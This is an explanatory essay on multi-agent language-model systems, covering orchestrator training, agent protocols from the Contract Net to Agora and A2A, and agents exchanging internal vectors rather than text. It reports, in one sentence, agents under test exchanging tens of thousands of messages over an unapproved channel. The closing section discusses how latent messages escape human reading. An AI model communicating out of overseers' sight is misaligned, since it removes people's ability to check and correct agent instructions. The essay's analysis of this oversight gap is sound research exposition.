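Kobayashi and colleagues also froze the lower model while a higher one learned to direct it, and their system failed when both learned together. Freezing works in both cases because the lower model already has the skills it needs. But frozen subagents never get better at interpreting the orchestrator's briefs, so the orchestrator has to adapt to their weaknesses. If Moonshot later replaced the subagents with a different model, some of what the orchestrator had learned might no longer apply.

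An orchestrator in training may also learn to create subagents it doesn't need. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that Moonshot uses a measure called critical steps to distinguish real parallel progress from work that only looks parallel. Kimi announced that the trained system can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 steps, without roles or workflows written in advance. Moonshot later reported 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. These numbers show how large the system can get, but not whether 300 subagents do better than 30.

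Other researchers do the reverse and train a subagent while the main model stays frozen. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a search subagent that receives a reward of 1 if the frozen model answers correctly using the documents the subagent found, and 0 otherwise. The subagent thus learns to find documents that help that particular model answer correctly. Both approaches freeze one level while training the other, as HIRO's designers did when they tried freezing the worker.

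### Authority and responsibility

An order to a subagent also determines what the subagent can do. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models orchestrate, the orchestrator gives each new subagent a role, a model to run it, a set of tools and a local context, such as the brief. The subagent has to interpret the role and the brief, but the program enforces the choice of tools. A subagent that can search files but not edit them can't make the conflicting changes that worried Yan, however vague its brief.

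Designers can limit the orchestrator in the same way. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the orchestrator starts with tools for creating tasks, reading and writing on a shared board, and preparing a report. The program adds the tool for sending the report to the user only late in the run, which stops the orchestrator from settling on an early answer. A subagent that finishes its task returns to a pool and becomes a reviewer when it is next idle.

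Responsibility is harder to assign than authority, because the user sees only the orchestrator's answer, which may depend on a claim by a subagent whose searches the orchestrator never saw. Written instructions to be careful don't change this, but it helps to have a way to check the claim without trusting any agent in the chain, such as the links to sources that Anthropic's system adds at the end, or the original files instead of a summary.

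All of this assumes that one developer controls the whole chain and can read every trace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that keep their own private information and act for different people or organizations. It compares their failures with those found by Cemri and colleagues. Failing to ask for clarification and distorting the scope of a task both become more serious, and new failures appear, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a useful ability. An orchestrator working with another party's agent can't freeze it, choose its tools or inspect its reasoning. It can check only what the agent sends back, and the two may first have to agree on a format.

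## Agora and its predecessors: agents that agree on a protocol

Agents from different companies have no common developer to make their messages compatible, so they need a protocol that sets the messages' form and meaning. For decades, people designed these protocols before the agents ran. Agora, a system from 2024, leaves much of this work to the agents, which start in plain English and write a stricter protocol for requests that recur.

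### The Contract Net: announce, bid, award

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers, or nodes, that divide up work by negotiation. A node with a task to give out is the manager, and a node that takes the task on is a contractor. These roles last only as long as the task. A contractor can split its task and offer the parts to other nodes, which makes it a middle module.

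Smith's example comes from a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power, and others can process signals but have no sensors. One exchange goes like this:

1. Node 25 broadcasts a task, collecting signals, along with its own position and a deadline. Only nodes in area A that have a sensor may bid, and each bid must list the bidder's position and the name and type of every sensor.
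2. Node 42 ranks the announcements it has received by distance. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, it sends that manager, node 25, a bid listing sensors S1 and S2, which are of one type, and T1, which is of another.
3. Node 25 picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract to supply data from S1 and S2.

The manager and the contractor each choose the other, and neither needs the other's criteria to do so. The manager chooses contractors that give a good spread of sensors, while the contractor chooses a manager close enough for reliable communication.

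If nobody bids, the manager can request an immediate reply from the nodes giving their reasons. It can then wait and announce the task again if they are all busy, loosen the conditions if none is eligible, or wait until they have finished more attractive work if they all ranked the task too low. A robot's planner that detects only that a cup is still on the table has no such report to guide its next order.

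Smith fixed the fields of each message and supplied a simple grammar and a few general words, such as TASK and NAME. The user had to add words like SENSOR and decide what to put in each field, which Smith calls difficult. The nodes could therefore negotiate who would do a job, but not what the words meant.

### KQML and FIPA-ACL: a fixed type and an open content

The agent languages of the 1990s made this division explicit. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, 1995) describes KQML, a language in which every message has a type, called a performative, and content. The performative shows whether the sender is asserting the content, asking about it or requesting something. A program doesn't have to support every standard performative, but *The KQML Language* requires it to implement those it does support in the standard way.

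The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, published a similar language called FIPA-ACL. Of the thirteen message fields that FIPA (2002) defines, only the performative is mandatory. An invented message might contain these four:

| Field | Entry | What gives the entry its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | inform | The FIPA standard |
| Language | KIF | The published grammar of KIF, a logical notation |
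| Ontology | weather-terms | The people who wrote this vocabulary |
| Content | (temperature london 38) | The vocabulary named in the line above |

Designers could agree on a single set of performatives because there are only a few basic things to do with a statement, such as assert it or ask whether it is true. Nobody could list everything agents might need to discuss, so the designers left the subject matter to ontologies, shared vocabularies that define the objects and relationships in one field.

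Agents that share a grammar also need a shared vocabulary. Finin and colleagues point out that a physicist and a car enthusiast who both speak English may mean different things by a "fast" car, and they make the same point about translating between agents' internal languages. Using KIF as a common format reduces the number of translators, as in Hinton's vision system, but it doesn't transfer the unstated assumptions in each agent's knowledge.

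FIPA-ACL has a standard reply, "not understood", for an agent that doesn't recognize part of a message. This doesn't help if the agent recognizes every symbol but misinterprets one. In the example, a receiver that works in Fahrenheit would take a very hot day for one just above freezing and would have no reason to reply "not understood". The ontology field should prevent this, but FIPA lets agents leave it out when everyone is expected to know the vocabulary. Even when they include it, someone has to write the vocabulary and program each agent to follow it.

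### Versatile, efficient or portable

Language models reduce this burden because they already have a large shared vocabulary. But running a language model for every message is expensive, and English is ambiguous. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, describe the choice as a conflict between three aims. A versatile protocol can carry many kinds of message, an efficient one needs little computation, and a portable one takes little work to adopt. Existing methods each fall short somewhere:

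| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed format for banking data | Cheap to run and easy to adopt | Covers only banking |
| Documents based on ontologies | Can describe almost anything | Developers have to program each ontology |
| English between language models | Covers any subject with little programming | Each message is expensive and may be ambiguous |

The conflict is a useful rule of thumb, but Marro and colleagues support it with examples rather than a proof. Their classification of RDF, a format used with ontologies, also shifts. They first describe it as versatile but laborious to adopt, and later give it as their example of portability.

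Agora's agents use different methods depending on how often a type of message recurs, rather than a single format with all three advantages. They therefore run language models mainly for rare requests and for working out new protocols.

### Two agents write a protocol

In the smaller of the paper's two demonstrations, one agent manages bookings for guided tours of London and another provides weather forecasts. The first runs on Meta's Llama 3 405B and the second on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They move from English to code in five steps:

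1. The tour agent asks in English for the forecast for a certain day. The weather agent looks it up and replies that it will be rainy and 11 degrees Celsius, with 12 mm of rain.
2. After repeated requests, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable protocol. It doesn't, so the tour agent proposes one. A request will contain a date and a location, and a reply will contain the weather condition, temperature and precipitation.
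3. The weather agent adds a date format, specifies Celsius and millimeters, and limits the condition to "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". The tour agent accepts and writes out the final version, called a protocol document.
4. Each agent's language model writes a short program to handle its own side of the exchange.
5. From then on, the tour agent sends only the date, the location, the document's hash and an address where the document is stored. Ordinary code produces the reply.

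A hash is a short string calculated from a text. Even a small edit gives a different hash, so two agents can confirm that they are using the same document without a central registry to number the protocols. An agent that receives an unfamiliar hash can download the document, check that it matches the hash, and either have its language model answer the request or write code to handle it. It can also reject the protocol. If the code fails, the agents can go back to English.

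Agents that learn a code from reward have no written explanation of it to give a new partner. In Agora, the protocol document provides that explanation, so the tour agent could use the document with another weather service if the first went offline.

The survey *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes the document as specifying the syntax and semantics of a task. But a matching hash proves only that both agents have the same text, not that they interpret it the same way. The weather protocol defines a location only as a string of characters, so one program might take "London" to mean the city in England and another the one in Ontario.

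The protocol also has no term for fog. The modules in the 1993 maze could not add a sixth command, but these agents could negotiate a fifth weather condition if something alerted them to the need. A program that reports fog as "cloudy" runs without an error, so the agents would not return to English to revise the protocol.

Negotiating the protocol and writing the code cost $0.043 in language-model fees, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average. If running the code is practically free, the protocol becomes cheaper than English by the third exchange, since three exchanges in English would cost $0.060.

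### The demonstration with a hundred agents

The larger demonstration had 85 assistant agents, which sent requests, and 15 servers, which offered services such as booking hotels, calling taxis and ordering food. They ran on three language models and two kinds of database. Marro and colleagues generated 1,000 requests and ran them twice, once with Agora and once with every message in English.

The English version used $36.23 in language-model fees and the Agora version $7.67, a little over a fifth as much. The gap grew during the run as more agents switched to code. Applying the paper's percentages to the total gives this breakdown for Agora:

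| Activity | Share of fees | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating in English | 54% | $4.14 |
| Checking whether an existing protocol would do | 22% | $1.69 |
| Writing code for protocols | 17% | $1.30 |
| Negotiating protocols | 6% | $0.46 |

Negotiating a protocol was the most expensive activity each time, but it was rare, partly because the agents shared finished protocol documents through three databases. Some groups of agents independently wrote similar protocols for the same job, but they could still work together because the sender chose one of the available documents and the receiver could read it. Separately trained Hanabi players, by contrast, misread each other's hints.

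The saving was measured, but it depends on how often requests repeat. Marro and colleagues gave a few assistants far more requests than the rest, to imitate real networks, and a network with more one-off requests would save less. They compared Agora only with English, not with formats that human programmers had written in advance.

The evidence that the agents organized themselves is weaker. In one case, a restaurant agent received an order and asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service then checked the traffic with a third agent. None of them had information about the whole chain. The agents worked out how to phrase their requests, but the researchers had set beforehand which servers each one could contact.

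The agents did not decide for themselves when a protocol was worth the expense either. A counter prompted an assistant to look for an existing protocol after three exchanges of the same kind with a server, and to negotiate a new one after five. A server asked for a negotiation after ten exchanges in English, counted across all assistants. Marro and colleagues write that an incentive to be efficient kept the agents from settling on the needlessly long messages that neural networks had used in earlier research. Since the counters triggered the switch to protocols, the demonstration doesn't show that the agents would have shortened their messages on their own.

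Several other conditions made the test easier than real use. Every task needed only one round of communication, and some of the tools were imitations, such as a taxi service that didn't assign any taxis. The agents had no reason to mislead each other, as agents from competing companies might. Marro and colleagues report that eight requests failed because Google's Gemini service didn't respond, but they don't report how many of the other answers were correct, so the code may have made more or fewer mistakes than the language models it replaced.

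### Agent2Agent: a common envelope

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, announced in April 2025, gives agents from different companies a common form for messages and tasks. The agent that wants something done is the client, and the one that does it is the remote agent. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, explains the main things it standardizes:

- Discovery: the remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives its address, its skills and the way a client must prove its identity.
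- Message format: each message has one or more parts, and each part holds text, a file or structured data.
- Task states: a task can be submitted, working, waiting for input, waiting for authorization, completed, failed, canceled or rejected.

In the Contract Net, the manager announced a task and suitable nodes offered to do it. A2A instead has the remote agent describe its skills in advance on a card, which the client has to find. The card may be at a standard web address or in a private registry, but A2A doesn't define a standard way to search registries.

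The "waiting for input" state gives a remote agent a standard way to ask for missing information, though the agent still has to recognize that something is missing. In the runs that Cemri and colleagues studied, agents often failed to ask.

A2A leaves most of the subject matter to natural language. The card describes each skill in words, with example prompts, and the client has to judge whether the skill suits the job. The request can be ordinary English, so the client also has to write a good brief. When a task is marked "completed", the remote agent has finished, but its answer may be wrong. A2A doesn't show the client how the agent arrived at that answer.

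The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) credits A2A with "a common semantic model", but it also quotes Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, who calls A2A a "syntactic layer" and sees room for richer semantics. Both descriptions are partly right. Two agents that use A2A agree on what "canceled" means, but they may disagree about what counts as an urgent delivery. Agora's protocol documents could help with such disagreements, since an A2A message can carry structured data in any format the agents have agreed on.

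The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and databases, while A2A connects it to other agents, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). An agent might use MCP to look up a temperature in a database and A2A to ask a travel agent to replan a trip around the weather. The travel agent could ask a question first or turn the job down.

A standard covers only the messages that agents send through it. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents being tested had exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a channel nobody had approved.

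### Who runs A2A, and who uses it

In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Two months later, IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026. In August 2026, the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which works under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. This arrangement is meant to prevent any one company from controlling the standard.

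The Linux Foundation announced in April 2026 that more than 150 organizations supported A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms, and the foundation reports production use in areas such as supply chains and insurance. These are the project's own claims, and the number of supporters doesn't show how much work their agents delegate to each other.

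TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* is more cautious. In it, Mohamed Khalfallah, a partner at the consultancy Emerton Data, says that users are still building agents for single tasks, such as collecting documents. His firm uses MCP heavily but has made little use of A2A so far. In advertising, agents for buyers and sellers negotiate deals. Rijo reports that the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, also mainly use MCP and keep A2A for conversational queries.

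## Language models that exchange internal states

Agents that use Agora or A2A still have to turn what they have worked out into text. A language model writes a message one token at a time, and at each step it reduces a long vector to a single token, which may lose information. The receiver then has to process the whole message before replying. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) gives these as reasons for letting models send their vectors directly and counts more than fifteen methods for doing so.

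As Hinton explained, a network can't use a different network's raw vectors. Copies of one model can share their internal states directly, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out, but different models generally need translation.

### The same distinctions along different axes

Suppose that two models each represent a word with two numbers:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
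| Sheep | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Gate | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Barn | (1, −3) | (3, 1) |

Model B's vectors are model A's rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, so (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). The rotation preserves how the words relate to each other, so sheep and gate, for example, are 45 degrees apart in both models. But if model A sends its vector for sheep, (3, 1), model B will decode it as barn.

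Two paired examples are enough to find the rotation. Give both models the words "sheep" and "gate", and look for four numbers that convert A's vector (*x*, *y*) into B's:

(*ax* + *by*, *cx* + *dy*)

Sheep requires 3*a* + *b* = −1 and 3*c* + *d* = 3. Gate requires *a* + 2*b* = −2 and *c* + 2*d* = 1. The only solution is *a* = 0, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0, which is the 90-degree turn. The turn also correctly converts barn, which was not one of the examples, from (1, −3) to (3, 1).

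Real vectors are much longer. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, this kind of conversion has more than a million unknowns and needs at least 1,024 paired examples. The conversion would also be approximate, because two real networks rarely differ by an exact rotation.

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network several times to compress images of handwritten digits into two numbers each. Each run placed the digits at different coordinates, but the distances between them stayed roughly the same.

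### Stitching two networks together

One remedy is stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a trained layer. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced such layers in 2015. The layer learns from examples how to convert the first network's internal states into ones the second can use, but each new pair of networks needs its own training.

Training a converter doesn't guarantee that the receiver can use the result. In one experiment in *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), a trained converter replaced a small language model's internal state with one from another model. The small model's average score on four multiple-choice tests fell from 37.0% to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options. When the converter combined the two states and added the result to the small model's own state, the average was 44.9%.

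### Describing a word by its similarity to others

Moschella and colleagues avoid training a converter. They choose a set of examples, called anchors, that both networks can process, and describe every other item by its similarity to them:

*r*(*x*) = [cos(*x*, *a*<sub>1</sub>), cos(*x*, *a*<sub>2</sub>), …, cos(*x*, *a*<sub>*k*</sub>)]

If sheep and gate are the anchors, barn becomes (0, −0.71) in both models, because a rotation doesn't change the angles between vectors. The description has one number per anchor, so the two models' own vectors can also have different numbers of dimensions.

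They tested this by training a classifier on the relative descriptions from one text encoder, then giving it descriptions from another without further training. The scores below combine precision and recall, with 100 being perfect, and are averaged across several encoders. The last column shows the scores for classifiers trained on raw vectors.

| Task | Relative, original encoder | Relative, new encoder | Raw vectors, new encoder |
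|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.5 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 97.4 | 80.5 | 7.0 |
| Exact star rating of a review | 48.9 | 33.2 | 19.0 |

The method also works across languages to some extent. A classifier trained in English to tell good reviews from bad ones scored 90.1 with its English encoder, 82.8 with a Spanish one and 65.7 with a Japanese one. The drop was largest for images, where one classifier choosing among 1,000 categories scored 78.9 with its own encoder and between 30.8 and 48.3 with three others.

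The anchors are still paired examples, because someone has to know which Spanish review corresponds to which English one. The receiving part also has to learn from relative descriptions, so this method can't connect two finished language models as they are.

### Translating without paired examples

In the two-dimensional example, someone could recover the rotation even without the labels. Gate is the shortest vector in both models, so rotating A's vectors until the shortest ones line up also lines up the other two. The vec2vec system, from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), relies on a similar regularity to translate text embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole passage.

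An adapter converts the vector from model A into a shared format, a common network processes it, and a second adapter converts the result into model B's terms. Without pairs, the program can't tell whether any single translation is right, so it trains the system on indirect checks:

- Another network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make this hard.
- A vector translated into B's terms and back again should return to where it started.
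- Passages that are similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

A translator could pass the first check while turning every passage about sheep into a realistic vector for barns. Removing either of the other checks reduced accuracy for one pair of models from 91% to 0%.

For the main test, Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages for each model, with different passages for the two. They then translated a vector and checked whether the closest of 8,192 vectors in the other model was the one for the same passage. It was between 82% and 100% of the time for models built on different base networks. (Several models with the same base network scored almost perfectly without any translation, so they say little about the method.)

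The same translators, trained on Wikipedia passages, were much less accurate on medical records, where their accuracy was between 1% and 60%. Translations into CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, were right at most 35% of the time. For one pair of models, accuracy was 1% when training used 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, and 81% when it used 50,000. Training was also unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best result.

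These results show that separately trained models organize passages in similar ways. But an embedding is a summary for searching and sorting text, and a subagent would need a message it could continue working from.

### Cache-to-Cache: adding one model's memory to another's

Most systems for language models send something richer, the KV cache, which serves as the model's working memory of the text. The cache holds two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at each layer of the transformer. To produce the next token, each layer compares the current position with all the stored keys to set a weight for each earlier token, then combines the tokens' values using those weights.

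In Cache-to-Cache, or C2C, two different models read the same question. A small network called a fuser then changes the receiver's cache *C* at each layer *n*, using the sender's cache *S* at a matching layer *m*:

*C*<sub>*n*</sub> ← *C*<sub>*n*</sub> + *F*<sub>*n*</sub>(*C*<sub>*n*</sub>, *S*<sub>*m*</sub>)

A learned gate can switch off the fusion for any layer. Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser, on 500,000 examples, and left both language models unchanged. The models can differ in size and family, and the program matches up their tokens when they split the text differently.

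The receiver in the main tests was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The text alternative had the sender write an analysis of the question, which the receiver read before answering. These are averages over four multiple-choice tests:

| Sender | Receiver alone | With text | With C2C | C2C's speed compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.0% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 3.5 times |
| Llama3.2-1B | 37.0% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 1.5 times |
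| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.0% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 14.4 times |

C2C is faster than exchanging text because the sender doesn't write anything. In one test of text exchange, a sender wrote 80 tokens per question, which took 1.3 of the total 1.6 seconds. With C2C, fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

The text method that C2C was compared with was weak, though. The senders had no training in writing for this receiver, while C2C's fuser had 478 million trained parameters, not far short of the receiver's 596 million. C2C's largest speed-up over text came with a sender that often failed to follow instructions and wrote far too much. The answers were only a letter or a few words long, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks.

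Another test makes it less clear what the gain consists of, because most of the 11 points appeared even when the sender had no knowledge that the receiver lacked. Fine-tuning the receiver on the same data, without a sender, raised its average to 41.5%. With C2C, the average reached 46.4% when the sender was a second copy of the receiver and 48.0% when it was a different model.

### LatentMAS: a team in which only one agent writes

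Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe LatentMAS, in which all the agents are copies of one model and nothing needs training. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence:

1. The planner reads the question. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds its final vector back in as its next input, and repeats this for up to 80 steps.
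2. The program copies the planner's whole KV cache, which covers both the question and these steps, and places it in front of the critic's own cache.
3. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn.
4. The solver writes the answer in words.

Even here, the first step requires a translation, because a model's output vectors represent information differently from its input vectors. The program calculates a conversion matrix from the model's input and output weights. This conversion raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points on three tests.

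Zou and colleagues compared this with a team that had the same roles but passed on its reasoning as text. These results are for Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, LatentMAS | Tokens, text | Tokens, LatentMAS | Seconds, text | Seconds, LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.3% | 93.8% | 2,324 | 860 | 1,739 | 543 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 94.6% | 94.4% | 2,252 | 529 | 2,059 | 703 |
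| Medical questions (MedQA) | 75.0% | 75.3% | 4,260 | 1,555 | 1,923 | 928 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 69.5% | 74.6% | 3,695 | 1,164 | 3,628 | 1,275 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 45,088 | 8,699 | 3,150 | 820 |

The savings in tokens and time are large and consistent, but accuracy changes little on most tasks. The paper's headline improvement of up to 14.6% is for LatentMAS over a single model. Compared with teams that used text, the average gain was 2.8% for agents working in sequence and 4.6% when several specialists reported to a summarizer.

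The savings also depend on how much the text team wrote. Each of its agents passed on its full reasoning rather than a short report. Shorter messages would have reduced the savings, though they might also have made the text team less accurate.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

All the agents in LatentMAS receive the question, so any of them could have answered it alone. A better score might mean that the receiver used the sender's reasoning, or only that an extra block of vectors changed how the receiver worked. Lowe and colleagues found agents whose messages looked meaningful but had no effect. The messages in LatentMAS do have an effect, but it is unclear whether that effect depends on what they contain.

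Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separated the two by giving the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different question. Any effect that remains can't depend on the content of the right message. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with sending no message:

| Model and test | Right message | Message for another question | Difference |
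|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

In the last row, more than half of the gain came from having a message of any kind. In the first row, the total effect was close to zero because a useful message offset the harm from the extra vectors. The GSM8K tests used only 100 and 60 questions, so the reversal between the two models may not appear in a larger test.

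A larger study used a task that the receiver could not do alone. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the sender four made-up facts, each linking an invented name to an invented word. The receiver saw only a word and had to say which name went with it. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it scored about 24%, roughly chance. When it received the cache for another question, it usually gave the answer that matched that cache, so it was clearly using the content.

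On standard benchmarks, the content of the message made little difference. Cheng and colleagues found that swapping in another question's cache changed the accuracy of the Qwen3 models they tested by less than 2.8 points. On MedQA, the swap lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while replacing the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7. A researcher who tested only zeros would have concluded that the message was valuable, but accuracy may have dropped only because zeros are so unlike the receiver's normal input.

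LatentMAS can therefore carry private information between copies of a model, as an orchestrator must when it has read files that its subagent hasn't. The transfer sometimes loses information, though Zou and colleagues claim it is lossless. Mistral-Nemo, another model in the study, scored about 85% with the right cache and almost 100% when it read the facts itself.

C2C did worse on the same kind of test. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the sender's facts through the fuser that C2C's developers had released. The likely reason is that both models were given the same text during training, so the fuser never had to learn to pass on something that only the sender had read. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) also notes that C2C fuses caches of the same input.

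Written messages need the same test. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), giving the receiver a message about a different question changed 4% to 30% of its answers. The message about the actual question produced more correct answers than the mismatched one in six of seven comparisons, but in some the advantage was tiny.

### Systems from 2026

*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends vectors from one model's final layer to another model, after applying a rotation or reflection that converts them into the form the receiver takes as input. It calculates the rotation or reflection with a formula, so nothing needs training. StateBridge had the best score, or tied for it, in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

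*Swarm Telepathy* (2026) converts KV caches between models from different families. Unlike in C2C, the receiver doesn't have to read the text first. This is closer to what delegation requires, because a subagent's report is meant to spare the orchestrator from reading all the sources. The paper tests the method on 17 benchmarks and reports that compressed caches served teams of agents better than written summaries.

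The clearest result comes from diffusion language models, which revise a whole draft repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026), one such model compressed its unfinished draft into four vectors and passed them to another. Each model had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver answered correctly 80.8% of the time with the correct message and 46.8% of the time with a message from another example. Four vectors were therefore enough to carry a useful part of one fact, and the difference in accuracy rules out the possibility that any message would have helped as much.

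Connecting many different models still takes many converters if each pair needs its own, as *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) points out about C2C. A shared format, as in Hinton's imaginary vision system, would reduce that number. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) trains such a format, even for models trained entirely separately, but the models must all divide text into the same tokens, which they wouldn't need to do if they communicated in English.

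### Reading the messages

If an orchestrator tells a subagent in English to leave out 2025, a person can compare the instruction with the user's request and correct it, but a KV cache contains no text to check. Cheng and colleagues consider the lack of a readable transcript a drawback of sending caches, and people who supervise robots have the same problem when a planner passes down a vector.

Defenders of vectors can reply that text also leaves things out. Claude used the idea of a spider to answer a question without writing the word, and the subagents in Yan's example made decisions about visual style that no message mentioned. But when two agents communicate only in text, a reader can see everything the receiver got from the sender, even if the sender's reasons are missing. The reader can't see this directly when the agents exchange vectors.

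Another reply is that people can build decoders. LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts an agent's vectors into readable text. Jha and colleagues' experiments with emails give some idea of how much a decoder might recover. They translated the emails' embeddings into a known model's embedding space, then used an existing tool to reconstruct the text. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails, as judged by GPT-4o. One email said that an expense report was ready for approval. The reconstruction mentioned only an "upcoming expense statement" and omitted the request for action, which someone checking an order needs to see. A full cache contains more information than a single embedding, so a decoder for caches might recover more.

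Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could improve privacy because it exposes less text. The email experiments are also a reason to be cautious about this claim, because an outsider with only the vectors could still learn names, dates and financial details.

Another weakness of a decoded message is that the receiver acts on the vector and never on the decoded text. The same was true of the sentence that Shentu and colleagues' robot planner produced beside its vector. To test a decoder, an experimenter has to change the part of the vector that supposedly means "leave out 2025" and see whether the subagent starts searching 2025. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test inside one model when they replaced "spider" with "ant".
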